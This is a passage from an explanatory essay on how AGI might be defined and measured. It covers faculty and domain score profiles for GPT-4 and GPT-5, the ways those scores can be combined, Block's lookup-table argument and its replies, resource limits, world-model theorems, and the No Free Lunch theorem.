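A later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), counts broad mental abilities instead of tasks. Eight of its ten "faculties" are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

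The researchers propose to test a system on private tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and report the share of people the system outperforms. This gives a profile of ten percentiles with no overall total. The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems, and the researchers say that several faculties, including learning and attention, still lack good tests.

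Burnell and colleagues hold that a system cannot match the generality of human intelligence if it lags behind people in even one faculty. This is stricter about breadth than the "most tasks" rule, since strength in nine faculties can't make up for weakness in the tenth. The comparison group is less demanding, though, because it consists of ordinary adults, not just those with the skill in question.

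Burnell and colleagues' protocol tests a whole system, including its built-in tools and any other models it calls, because outsiders often can't separate the core model from the rest, and the core model's score alone wouldn't predict how the product performs. They acknowledge that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If a system looks up historical events online, the test also measures its searching more than its memory. They recommend at least giving the human participants the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

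### Ten domains at ten per cent each

*A Definition of AGI*, the October 2025 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, does produce a total. It derives ten domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI. The paper scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

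| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each domain is divided into narrower abilities that are scored separately. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and understanding what other people know. It got half marks for induction and none for adaptation, which involves working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. Neither model scored any points for long-term memory storage, which includes remembering yesterday's conversation or a user's corrections.

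Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the exact questions, but two graders can reach different totals. The published scores also describe particular models at particular times. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses them as its figures for a frontier model.

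Hendrycks and colleagues warn against mistaking workarounds for breadth. They use the term "capability contortion" for a system's use of a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. One example is a model that can't store new memories, so it rereads a very long record of past work for each request. They argue that this uses a lot of computation and fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. Another example is a model that searches the web because it can't reliably recall what it learned in training. They argue that searching can't replace a lasting memory of private interactions.

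Hendrycks and colleagues' position conflicts with Burnell and colleagues' choice to test a system together with its tools. A model with web search might do well on a factual test under the 2026 protocol, but Hendrycks and colleagues would still want to know what it could recall unaided. They don't object to separate parts, and they suggest that long-term memory could be a module that continually adjusts the model's weights. Their practical objection is that current substitutes don't do everything a real memory does, and it would no longer apply to a substitute that did.

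### What an average hides

Because *A Definition of AGI* adds up domain scores, a strength in one domain can offset a weakness in another. Suppose one system scores 60 out of 100 in all ten domains, while another scores 100 in six and 0 in four. Both average 60. The other common ways to combine ten scores separate them sharply:

| Domain scores | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
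|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 in all ten | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 in six, 0 in four | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 in six, 1 in four | 60.4 | 16 | 2.5 | 1 |

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so a single zero makes it zero. The harmonic mean is ten divided by the sum of 1/score and penalises low scores even more. (We treat it as zero when any score is zero.)

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an average overstates generality because severe weaknesses limit everything else a system does. Fourati's alternative starts from a family of means:

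mean with exponent p = (average of scoreᵖ)^(1/p)

The generalized mean is the ordinary average at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls without limit. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, so the score doesn't depend on a single value of p. GPT-4 scores 7% by this measure and GPT-5 scores 24%. Their ordinary averages in Fourati's paper are 27% and 58%, though the published domain scores for GPT-5 add up to 57.

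The new scores are very sensitive to domain scores at or near zero. GPT-5's zero for memory storage should make its geometric mean zero, but Fourati reports 16 because the calculation replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. If that number were a thousand times smaller, the reported score would fall to about 8 with no change in GPT-5 itself. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30 for memory storage. By the published domain scores, its ordinary average would rise only from 57 to 60, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to 54.

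Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. As evidence for the measure, Fourati points out that GPT-5's 24% is closer to those scores than its ordinary average is. This is weak support because percentages on different tests have no fixed relation to each other, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have produced a different match.

The domain scores only partly support the claim that weaknesses limit everything else. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics despite scoring zero for memory storage and 4 out of 10 for working memory. A lack of memory storage matters much more for a project lasting several weeks than for a single calculus problem.

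The right way to combine scores therefore depends on the work. Suppose a score of 60 means a system handles 60% of requests in that domain correctly. If customers send equal numbers of separate requests in all ten domains, both systems get 60% right, and the average describes them well. If a job needs two of the domains in which the uneven system scores 100, that system always succeeds, while the even one succeeds only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6, assuming independent errors). If a job needs all ten domains, the uneven system always fails and the even one succeeds only about 0.6% of the time, so neither is much use.

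Breadth can also be measured without a total score. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and takes an agent's worst result in each family "under fixed resources". To reach a given level, the agent must pass a threshold in every family. This is one of the few proposals that fix the available resources as part of the measurement. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend reporting the whole profile with the total. They warn that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory storage would be severely limited by a form of amnesia.

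### Who chooses the domains?

All of these methods for combining scores need a list of domains, and critics object that any such list is arbitrary. *A Definition of AGI* and the DeepMind framework each list ten domains, but only the first has separate domains for mathematics and speed, and only the second has them for attention and metacognition.

Small changes to the list of domains can change the results a lot. Hendrycks and colleagues count working memory, memory storage and memory retrieval as three separate domains. If we merged these into one domain, scored by their average, and weighted the resulting eight domains equally, GPT-5's total would rise from 57 to about 65. Its minimum would rise from 0 to about 27, because the zero for storage would be averaged with the other two memory scores. Scoring a system by its lowest domain instead of its average therefore doesn't avoid the problem,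 and can make the choice of domains matter even more.

Excluding bodily abilities also has a large effect on the score. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reports that Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory abilities from a list of sixteen. If those six counted equally with the other ten and GPT-5 scored zero on all of them, its total would fall from 57 to about 36. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same theory of human abilities to choose only five domains and gives sensorimotor ability half the total weight. A system with perfect scores in the other four domains and no sensorimotor ability would get 50%.

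Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they took their domains from an established theory rather than inventing them to suit a particular model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) accepts that this gives the definition some stability, since its proponents can't revise the theory themselves. But it points out that they still had to choose the weights, the rule for combining scores and the way to adapt human tests to machines. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

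Tests designed for people may also mean less when a machine takes them. Legg and Hutter made this objection in 2007 to an earlier proposal to judge machines by human intelligence tests. Such tests rely on the assumption that the test-taker isn't "simply a collection of specialised algorithms" for answering the usual questions. That is a safe assumption about a person, so a person's score helps predict how they will do on problems outside the test. A machine could score respectably with one program for number series, another for shapes and a third for verbal analogies, and be almost useless at anything else. Burnell and colleagues recommend private questions, which would expose programs that had only memorised answers, but not a collection that was good at every kind of question on the test. To expose that, evaluators would have to add kinds of task that the collection's designers hadn't anticipated.

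## Why should a limit on resources matter?

A collection of narrow programs can pass a test if the designers foresaw every kind of question on it. In the extreme case, each possible question has its own program, which only prints a stored answer. The philosopher Ned Block used a machine like this to argue that behaviour alone can't settle whether something is intelligent. The replies to Block give one of the main reasons for thinking that a general intelligence has to work within a limit on resources.

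### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) started from an improved version of the Turing test, in which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He imagined a team of programmers listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keeping those in which the second person always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team could write them as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. After the judge's next remark, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and it repeats this process until the hour is up.

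The machine would chat as well as Aunt Bertha, but Block judged that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every joke and argument in advance. Block compared it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The copier's brilliant games are no evidence of the copier's intelligence. Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. If so, two systems could match on every possible test, not just on ten tasks like Systems A and B, even though only one was intelligent.

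The machine would have to be enormous. Block supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block argued that size is irrelevant to a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence is defined as the capacity to reply sensibly, a single logically possible counterexample refutes the definition, even if nobody could build it.

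### How large would the table have to be?

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber granted that Block's machine is logically possible. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007), he asked instead what a judge could conclude about a machine that has to fit inside the real universe.

Shieber's argument begins by supposing that the judge picks 1,000 conversations at random from all possible conversations, and the machine handles at least 75% of them sensibly. If the machine could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance of it doing this well would be less than about 1 in 10²⁷. The judge can therefore be practically certain that the machine has a general capacity and didn't just get lucky.

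English carries about one bit per character, or five per word, and each extra bit doubles the number of conversations that a lookup table of whole conversations must cover. Shieber put the storage capacity of the universe at no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits. A table of that size would be too small for conversations longer than about 670 bits, which is roughly 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. A machine that passes longer tests must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

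The exact size of the limit hardly affects this result. If the universe could hold 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many bits, the test would still need to be only about 800 words long. Shieber had to assume only that memory is finite and not fantastically larger than physicists believe.

The argument depends on the judge being free to ask anything. If the judge keeps to topics that the programmers have prepared for, a small table may be enough to pass the test. Block also suggested that a modest table combined with some conversational tricks could do as well as most people, who get bored and lose track of the conversation. Shieber claimed only to have answered Block's objection, not to have proved that everything that passes a Turing test is intelligent.

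Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, imagined a person who can't add but has to return the total of any twenty ten-digit numbers. The person could look up each total in a book, but there are 10¹⁰ possibilities for each number, so a complete book would need (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque put the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so every atom would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ totals. If the book had only 10²⁰ entries, the chance of finding a randomly chosen list in it would be 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

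Another book, short enough to fit in a pamphlet, contains the 100 sums of two single digits and instructions for using them. The person adds up the last digits of all twenty numbers, writes down the last digit of the total, carries the rest to the next column, and repeats the process there. Levesque argued that someone who memorises this pamphlet has learned to add, whereas someone who uses the complete table has only learned to look things up.

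Levesque also considered a method between these extremes. A device stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, and the person combines those sums to get the total. The three methods need very different amounts of storage:

| Method | Stored sums for a list of 20 numbers | Stored sums for a list of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the whole total | 10²⁰⁰ | 10²¹⁰ |
| Combine sums of ten-digit numbers | 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ |
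| Combine sums of single digits | 100 | 100 |

Levesque counted the device with 10²⁰ entries as a way of adding, even though it was about the largest store anyone could have built in 2009. The device splits the problem into pieces, looks them up and combines the results, so its method extends easily to longer lists, whereas the complete table has to grow ten billion times larger for every extra number. Adding therefore differs from looking up in how the method extends to new cases, not in how much it stores.

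A limit on resources doesn't exclude everything that Block regarded as unintelligent. Block also imagined a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. Simulating a second hour takes about as much work as the first, so this machine avoids the table's explosive growth, but Block still doubted that it was intelligent. Many people would disagree, since the simulation copies the process that makes you intelligent. Block himself made a similar claim about a machine that runs a theory of your psychology, and later told Shieber that it went too far. A limit thus gives a good reason to reject memorised answers, but it doesn't settle which of the remaining processes are intelligent.

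### Definitions that include the limit

Some researchers include the limit in their definition of intelligence. *What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) quotes Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Having insufficient resources is a stronger condition than having finite ones. A pocket calculator has very little memory, but it has enough for every sum that fits on its display, so it needs no way of choosing what to leave out.

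Xu's own definition of intelligence requires only *limited* resources, so that ordinary machine learning can qualify. For general intelligence, Xu adds that the environment must be "open", meaning that its problems have no fixed boundary and future events may invalidate what the system has learned. Any limited system will eventually have too little knowledge or memory for such an environment, so Xu considers this definition of general intelligence almost equivalent to Wang's.

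One objection to definitions that include a resource limit is that if a system runs short of resources, its owners can buy more. Xu accepts this for special-purpose algorithms, but not for a general-purpose system, which faces problems nobody has specified. Its data will eventually exceed its capacity, and it will have to forget some of it sensibly. But Xu treats the limit as an axiom too intuitive to need much argument, so a critic who doesn't share the intuition has little reason to accept it.

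Xu also says that if the problems were known in advance, some special-purpose system would most probably beat any general one. The case for a general system therefore depends on not knowing which problems will come up. Among earlier descriptions of AGI, Xu lists the idea that an AGI is a general *system*, not a general *algorithm* that developers use to produce another solver for each new problem. DeepMind's DQN, with a separately trained network for every Atari game, would be a general algorithm in this sense.

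In 2010, Ben Goertzel proposed a different way to include resources, a measure called "efficient pragmatic general intelligence". It divides an agent's performance on each goal by the computational effort the agent spent on it, then averages the results over many goals and environments. If one agent earns 0.9 with 1,000 units of computation and another earns 0.6 with 100, their scores are 0.0009 and 0.006, so the second agent does better. But a trivial program that earns 0.05 with a single unit scores 0.05, which is higher than both. A ratio on its own can therefore reward using little computation more than competence. The measure also counts effort separately for each goal, so it doesn't require the goals to share a budget.

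In a 2025 overview of the field, Michael Timothy Bennett defined intelligence as adaptation and AGI as an "artificial scientist". Bennett argued that better hardware had recently allowed AI models to grow, and that the main bottlenecks were now how much data and energy systems need. The comparison with a scientist suits a definition based on limited resources, because nobody can store the answers to research questions in advance and every experiment takes time and money.

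The main alternative is an ideal with no limit on resources. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It would need infinite computation, so people can only build approximations of it.

AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence, but it fails Wang's definition because it always has enough resources. The disagreement is partly verbal, since both sides accept that real machines have limits, but it also has a practical side. AIXI can reconsider every hypothesis from scratch at each step, so it never has to reuse a method, summarise what it has seen or forget anything. A theory of AIXI can therefore identify the best action without explaining why a real system should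 organise its knowledge in one way rather than another.

### What must a limited memory keep?

Suppose a clerk watches ten flips of a coin that may be biased, then has to discard the record and keep only a note. Later, a customer will offer a bet on the next flip. If customers only offer bets on heads at even odds, the note needs just one bit, which records whether there were more than five heads.

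If customers may offer any odds, one bit is no longer enough. The clerk started with no idea of the bias, so each possible number of heads, from 0 to 10, gives a different probability for the next flip. For any two of those numbers, some bet is worth taking in one case and not in the other. So the note must include the number of heads, but it can leave out the order of the flips. The eleven possible numbers fit into four bits, while the complete record takes ten.

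John Wentworth proved a general version of this result, which people often call the "gooder regulator" theorem. The name refers to the "good regulator" theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who claimed in 1970 that anything that controls a system well must also be a model of it. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021), he pointed out that Conant and Ashby would count a device as a "model" even if it just copied the state of the system it regulates. Wentworth's version has four conditions:

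- The system makes the best possible decisions, given what it knows.
- Information arrives in at least two stages, and the system has to remember what it needs from the earlier stage.
- Memory is costly, so the system keeps as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- The later information can set many different tasks. Whenever two early observations justify different beliefs about the world, at least one of these tasks has a different best response in the two cases.

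Under these conditions, the memory must contain exactly the probabilities that the early observations give to each possible state of the world. The proof starts with two observations that justify the same beliefs. They call for the same response to every later task, so a memory that distinguishes them wastes space. When two observations justify different beliefs, some later task requires different responses, so a memory that doesn't distinguish them will lead to a worse decision. The system can encode the probabilities in any form, just as the clerk could write the number of heads in Roman numerals.

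Only a clerk who faces many possible bets and has to save space must reduce the record to a model of the coin. A clerk who faced only one kind of bet could keep a much cruder note, and one with unlimited paper could keep the whole record and work everything out later.

The theorem applies less exactly to real systems. The weights of a neural network are a kind of memory, since training fixes them before anyone knows which request will come next. But no real network makes perfect decisions, and ordinary training doesn't remove every unnecessary bit. The theorem also assumes that the minimum necessary memory is available. If the clerk had room for only two bits, the clerk would have to discard something useful, and Wentworth's result doesn't identify what.

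The example shows when separate specialists waste memory. Suppose ten specialists each handle bets at one set of odds, with the odds chosen so that the ten decisions together distinguish all eleven possible numbers of heads. If each specialist stores one bit recording whether to accept its bet, together they store ten bits, as many as the original record. A four-bit note of the number of heads would serve all ten, and they could share it while remaining separate programs. Scarce memory is therefore a reason to have specialists share information about the world, but not necessarily a reason to merge them into one network.

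### What does competence at many goals require?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related conclusion without limiting memory. It addresses a long debate over whether a capable agent needs an internal model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour can emerge from direct reactions to the world, which he called "its own best model".

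*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use the term "world model" for quite different things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state will lead to each possible next state. They consider agents that can pursue any goal made up of a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or of a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

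A robot that grips a cup successfully 70% of the time can illustrate how they recover the model. We don't know this figure, but we can give the robot goals. We ask it either to succeed at most five times in ten attempts or to succeed more than five times, and to show its choice by its first move. A competent robot will choose "more than five". We repeat the request with six and then seven. At seven, the robot will switch to "at most", because it has a 62% chance of succeeding seven times or fewer. The switch suggests that the probability of a successful grip is about 7/10.

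The general result limits the error of such an estimate:

error ≤ √(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here *p* is the true probability, *n* is the greatest depth of goal the agent can handle, and δ is its maximum failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If *p* is 0.5, a perfect agent that handles goals of depth 51 reveals the probability to within √(0.5 ÷ 50) = 0.1. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one reveals it equally accurately if it can handle depth 101. Performing better or handling deeper goals therefore requires more accurate information about the world.

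The team also tested the idea in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in line with the theory as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. A further theorem shows that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can act perfectly without its behaviour revealing anything about these probabilities. The earlier result therefore depends on planning over several steps, not just on having many goals.

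The main theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which the probabilities never change and the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the complete state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes these last two assumptions, though for randomised agents the failure rate has to be below one half. It also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough. It still requires a finite world in which every state can be reached from every other.

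Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that a world model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. Even an enormous lookup table that listed the best action for every history and every goal would satisfy the theorem, and an outsider could recover a world model by querying it. Competence at many goals therefore guarantees that the information is present in some form, but there is reason to expect a compact form only if storage is limited.

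What counts as a model is open to dispute. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model. They prove a different theorem, about how an outside observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task. Finding a model in this sense tells us less about how a system is built than finding a separate component inside it that makes predictions.

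Neither Wentworth's theorem nor the one by Richens and colleagues covers tasks that don't share a world. All of the clerk's bets are about one coin, and all of the robot's goals concern one set of states. No sequence of chess moves leads to a French sentence, so chess and translation don't form a world in which every state is reachable. We could join them with a menu that lets the agent enter either task and return. The agent would then need a model of both, but it could store two separate models. The theorems therefore explain why breadth within one world requires general knowledge of that world, but they don't show that one system should cover several unrelated worlds.

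### Does the size of the budget matter?

The main objection to these arguments is that a budget has no natural size. A human brain uses about 20 watts, and a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. A definition of AGI that set the limit at one brain would exclude a machine that did everything a person can do but needed twice the power. A limit of one data centre might allow thousands of specialist systems that share nothing. Any limit between these would be a choice about how much power to allow, and it would have to change whenever hardware improved.

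This objection defeats any definition that sets the boundary of intelligence at a particular budget. It is much weaker against the argument about lookup tables, because Shieber showed that even an extremely generous limit rules them out. It also has little force against Wang and Xu, who require only that a system's problems can outgrow its resources, whatever the amount. For a fixed list of ten known tasks, however, a rich enough owner could supply all the resources needed, and scarcity would no longer be a reason to prefer one design to another.

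A better reply is to look at how the required resources grow as tasks become longer or more numerous. This avoids having to choose a budget, and growth was the problem with the adding table, which became ten billion times larger with each extra number. This reply also fits the suggestion by David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell that intelligence means doing "more with less".

Block anticipated a version of this reply. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had described the task of intelligence as averting an exponential explosion of search. Block argued that if intelligence only has to postpone the explosion until the task is finished, a big enough table might qualify. But if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, because our methods may work only on problems of ordinary size. Block also called the condition an arbitrary patch, but Shieber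 replied that it has a clear purpose, because ruling out exponential storage is a precise way to rule out memorisation.

Block's point about people is a fair reason not to demand perfect efficiency on tasks of every length. But we can still compare two designs over a range that matters, such as ten to a thousand tasks, to see which runs out of resources first.

### Adding tasks to Systems A and B

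System A has ten specialists with one billion weights each. If every new task needs another specialist of the same size, 100 tasks take 100 billion weights and 1,000 tasks take a trillion. These totals are large, but they grow in proportion to the number of tasks, not exponentially. The argument that rules out Block's machine therefore doesn't rule out System A.

System B might grow more slowly. If the new tasks share structure with the old ones, one network can reuse what it has learned and may need few or no extra weights. If they share nothing, like the two random telephone directories, System B has to grow as fast as System A or lose some of its earlier skill. So steady growth isn't in itself a sign of poor intelligence, because no design could do better on tasks that are unrelated in the strong sense.

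The difference could be much larger for jobs that combine skills, such as explaining a chess position in French. Suppose that System A can't divide a job between its specialists, so its makers have to build another specialist for every combination. Ten skills have 1,023 combinations if we include each skill on its own, and twenty skills have more than a million:

| Version of System A | Weights for 10 skills | Weights for 20 skills |
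|---|---|---|
| Specialists that can work together | 10 billion | 20 billion |
| A separate specialist for every combination | 1.02 trillion | 1,049 trillion |

Doubling the number of skills doubles the size of the cooperative version but makes the other about a thousand times larger. Like the complete adding table, the other version stores ready-made solutions instead of combining parts. The cooperative version is more like the pamphlet of single-digit sums, even though its specialists share no weights. It needs a router that can break an unfamiliar job into pieces, give each piece to the right specialist and join the results. Even though System B is one network, the amount of training data it needs would grow in the same way as the larger version if it had to see examples of every combination before it could perform them.

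## Are people general, and do their abilities share a common resource?

One human brain can learn chess, French and how to read an X-ray, all on about 20 watts. People therefore seem to prove that a single system with a modest budget can cover many tasks, and several definitions of AGI use them as the standard. But in December 2025, two of the best-known AI researchers publicly disagreed about whether people are general at all.

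### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which machines play better than people because people can't explore enough sequences of moves or hold them in memory.

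Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that a brain is roughly a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. With enough time, memory and data, he said, a brain could in theory learn anything computable. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess, as well as science and the 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

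LeCun and Hassabis agree almost entirely about what people can do, but they assume different budgets. LeCun judges the brain with the memory and speed it has, while Hassabis judges what its design could do without those limits. Suppose a chess program examines 100 million positions before each move. A person with enough paper could follow its instructions by hand and play just as well, but at one minute per position, each move would take about 190 years.

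In February 2026 Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues developed LeCun's side of the argument in the paper that criticised existing definitions of AGI. They consider two reasons for calling people general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can plan, move around, think abstractly and do much else. The other is that people can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They argue that both reasons are circular, because each measures generality by the tasks that matter to people, and people do well on those tasks.

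Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. Writing a program that plays far better than he does isn't particularly hard, so on this view we call him good at chess only because other people are worse. They also reply to Hassabis that people can handle only "a tiny sliver" of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite.

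The claim that people can perform only a sliver of all possible tasks is correct. A rule that gives a yes-or-no verdict on the answers to ten yes-or-no questions must cover 1,024 possible sets of answers, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible rules. With 100 questions, just writing down a typical rule would take more than 10³⁰ bits. But every finite machine has the same limitation, so it can't distinguish a narrow system from a general one.

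The chess example is weaker because it uses skill to measure breadth. Someone who plays chess, cooks and keeps accounts moderately well is broad by a moderate standard. Compared with the best chess program in the world, that person fails at chess, and would probably fail at most other things judged equally strictly. Carlsen's losses to computers show that people are far from the highest possible skill at chess, but they don't show how many other things people can learn.

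### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as the field's goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They propose measuring it by how quickly it learns new skills. They leave open what makes a task useful.

SAI is broader than most definitions of AGI, since it includes everything people can do and more. But it drops the requirement that a system already have all the skills. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles Chollet's definition, although they reject his use of human performance as the benchmark.

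They are less clear about whether an SAI has to be one system. They describe "an agent" that acquires skills, but they also recommend building the strongest available specialists and combining them where necessary. Their slogan is that the same AI shouldn't fold proteins and laundry. But they allow that a single system might match a protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending different requests to different parts of itself. A version of System A that could quickly build a superhuman specialist for each new task would seem to qualify as an SAI, and so would a version of System B that learned equally fast.

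Their main evidence for specialisation is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which made large gains by concentrating on that one problem. AlphaFold shows how much a specialist can achieve, but to show that a generalist would have done worse, we would need to compare AlphaFold with one that had the same data, computation and engineering effort.

### What does the No Free Lunch theorem average over?

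Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that true generality is impossible because of the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which the mathematician David Wolpert proved for machine learning in 1996. According to the theorem, if we average over all possible problems and count each one equally, every learning method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen.

Four boxes are enough to show how this works. Each box either contains a ball or is empty. A learner opens boxes 1 and 2, finds a ball in each, and has to predict what is in boxes 3 and 4. One method predicts more of the same, and another predicts the opposite:

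| What boxes 3 and 4 contain | Correct predictions by "more of the same" | Correct predictions by "the opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, ball | 2 | 0 |
| Ball, empty | 1 | 1 |
| Empty, ball | 1 | 1 |
| Empty, empty | 0 | 2 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1** |

Any other method also averages one correct prediction out of two. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states the general result that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible ways of sorting things into two classes.

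The table gives equal weight to all four rows, so a pattern is as likely to reverse as to continue. Suppose instead that the boxes come from a factory that usually fills a whole batch, so the first row has a probability of 70% and the others 10% each. Predicting "more of the same" is then right 80% of the time, and predicting "the opposite" is right 20% of the time. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because the rows are no longer equally likely.

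Real problems are much more like the factory's boxes than the theorem's average. Almost all possible datasets are patternless. If we pick a long string of bits at random, the chance that some program at least 20 bits shorter can produce it is at most about 1 in 500,000. But Goldblum and colleagues found that real datasets can be compressed a great deal. They also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on links, rearranged the numbers as images, and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. The networks learned to make useful predictions, although the "images" had no spatial structure. Seemingly unrelated subjects can therefore share enough structure for one kind of learner to handle them all.

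A version of the theorem about optimisation, the search for the best option among many, also has an exact condition. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint explain that all search methods tie only if every problem in the set is equally likely and the set is "closed under permutation". This means that shuffling any problem's values among its options must produce a problem that is also in the set. For example, climbing uphill is a sensible way to find the highest point on a map of a real landscape, because neighbouring points usually have similar heights. A set closed under permutation must also include every scrambled version of that map, with summits next to seabeds. Igel and Toussaint think practical problems are unlikely to form such a set.

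Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the equal weighting of all problems as a tool for comparing methods, not a claim that they are equally likely in the real world. How well a method performs depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it meets. Wolpert warns that a method's defenders need a reason to think it suits the particular structure of real problems. Showing that those problems have structure isn't enough, since some other structure would favour "the opposite". For example, scientists normally choose between theories by checking them against new data. Over all possible problems, choosing the theory that does *worst* on the new data would succeed just as often.

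Philosophers disagree about how much justification we need. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) quotes Gerhard Schurz's reply that anyone who starts by weighting all possible worlds equally is already certain that the world is irregular and that learning from experience is hopeless. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) replaces the equal weights with a preference for simpler problems and proves that some methods then do better than others. It also describes algorithms that do very well on all structured classification problems, though a computer can only approximate them.

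The theorem therefore counts against a definition of AGI only if the definition weights every possible problem equally. Even Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence gives simple environments much more weight. The theorem also gives no advantage to specialists. A chess program does well at chess because it fits chess, but it does no better than any other program over all possible problems. The number of programs sharing the work doesn't matter either. System A's router and ten specialists together form one method of turning data into predictions, so the theorem applies to them exactly as it applies to System B.

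### Does more breadth leave less for each task?

Goldfeder and colleagues have a stronger argument that does not rely on a theorem. A learner has finite energy, so the more tasks it spreads that energy over, the less it has for each. They compare this to biology, where a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them.

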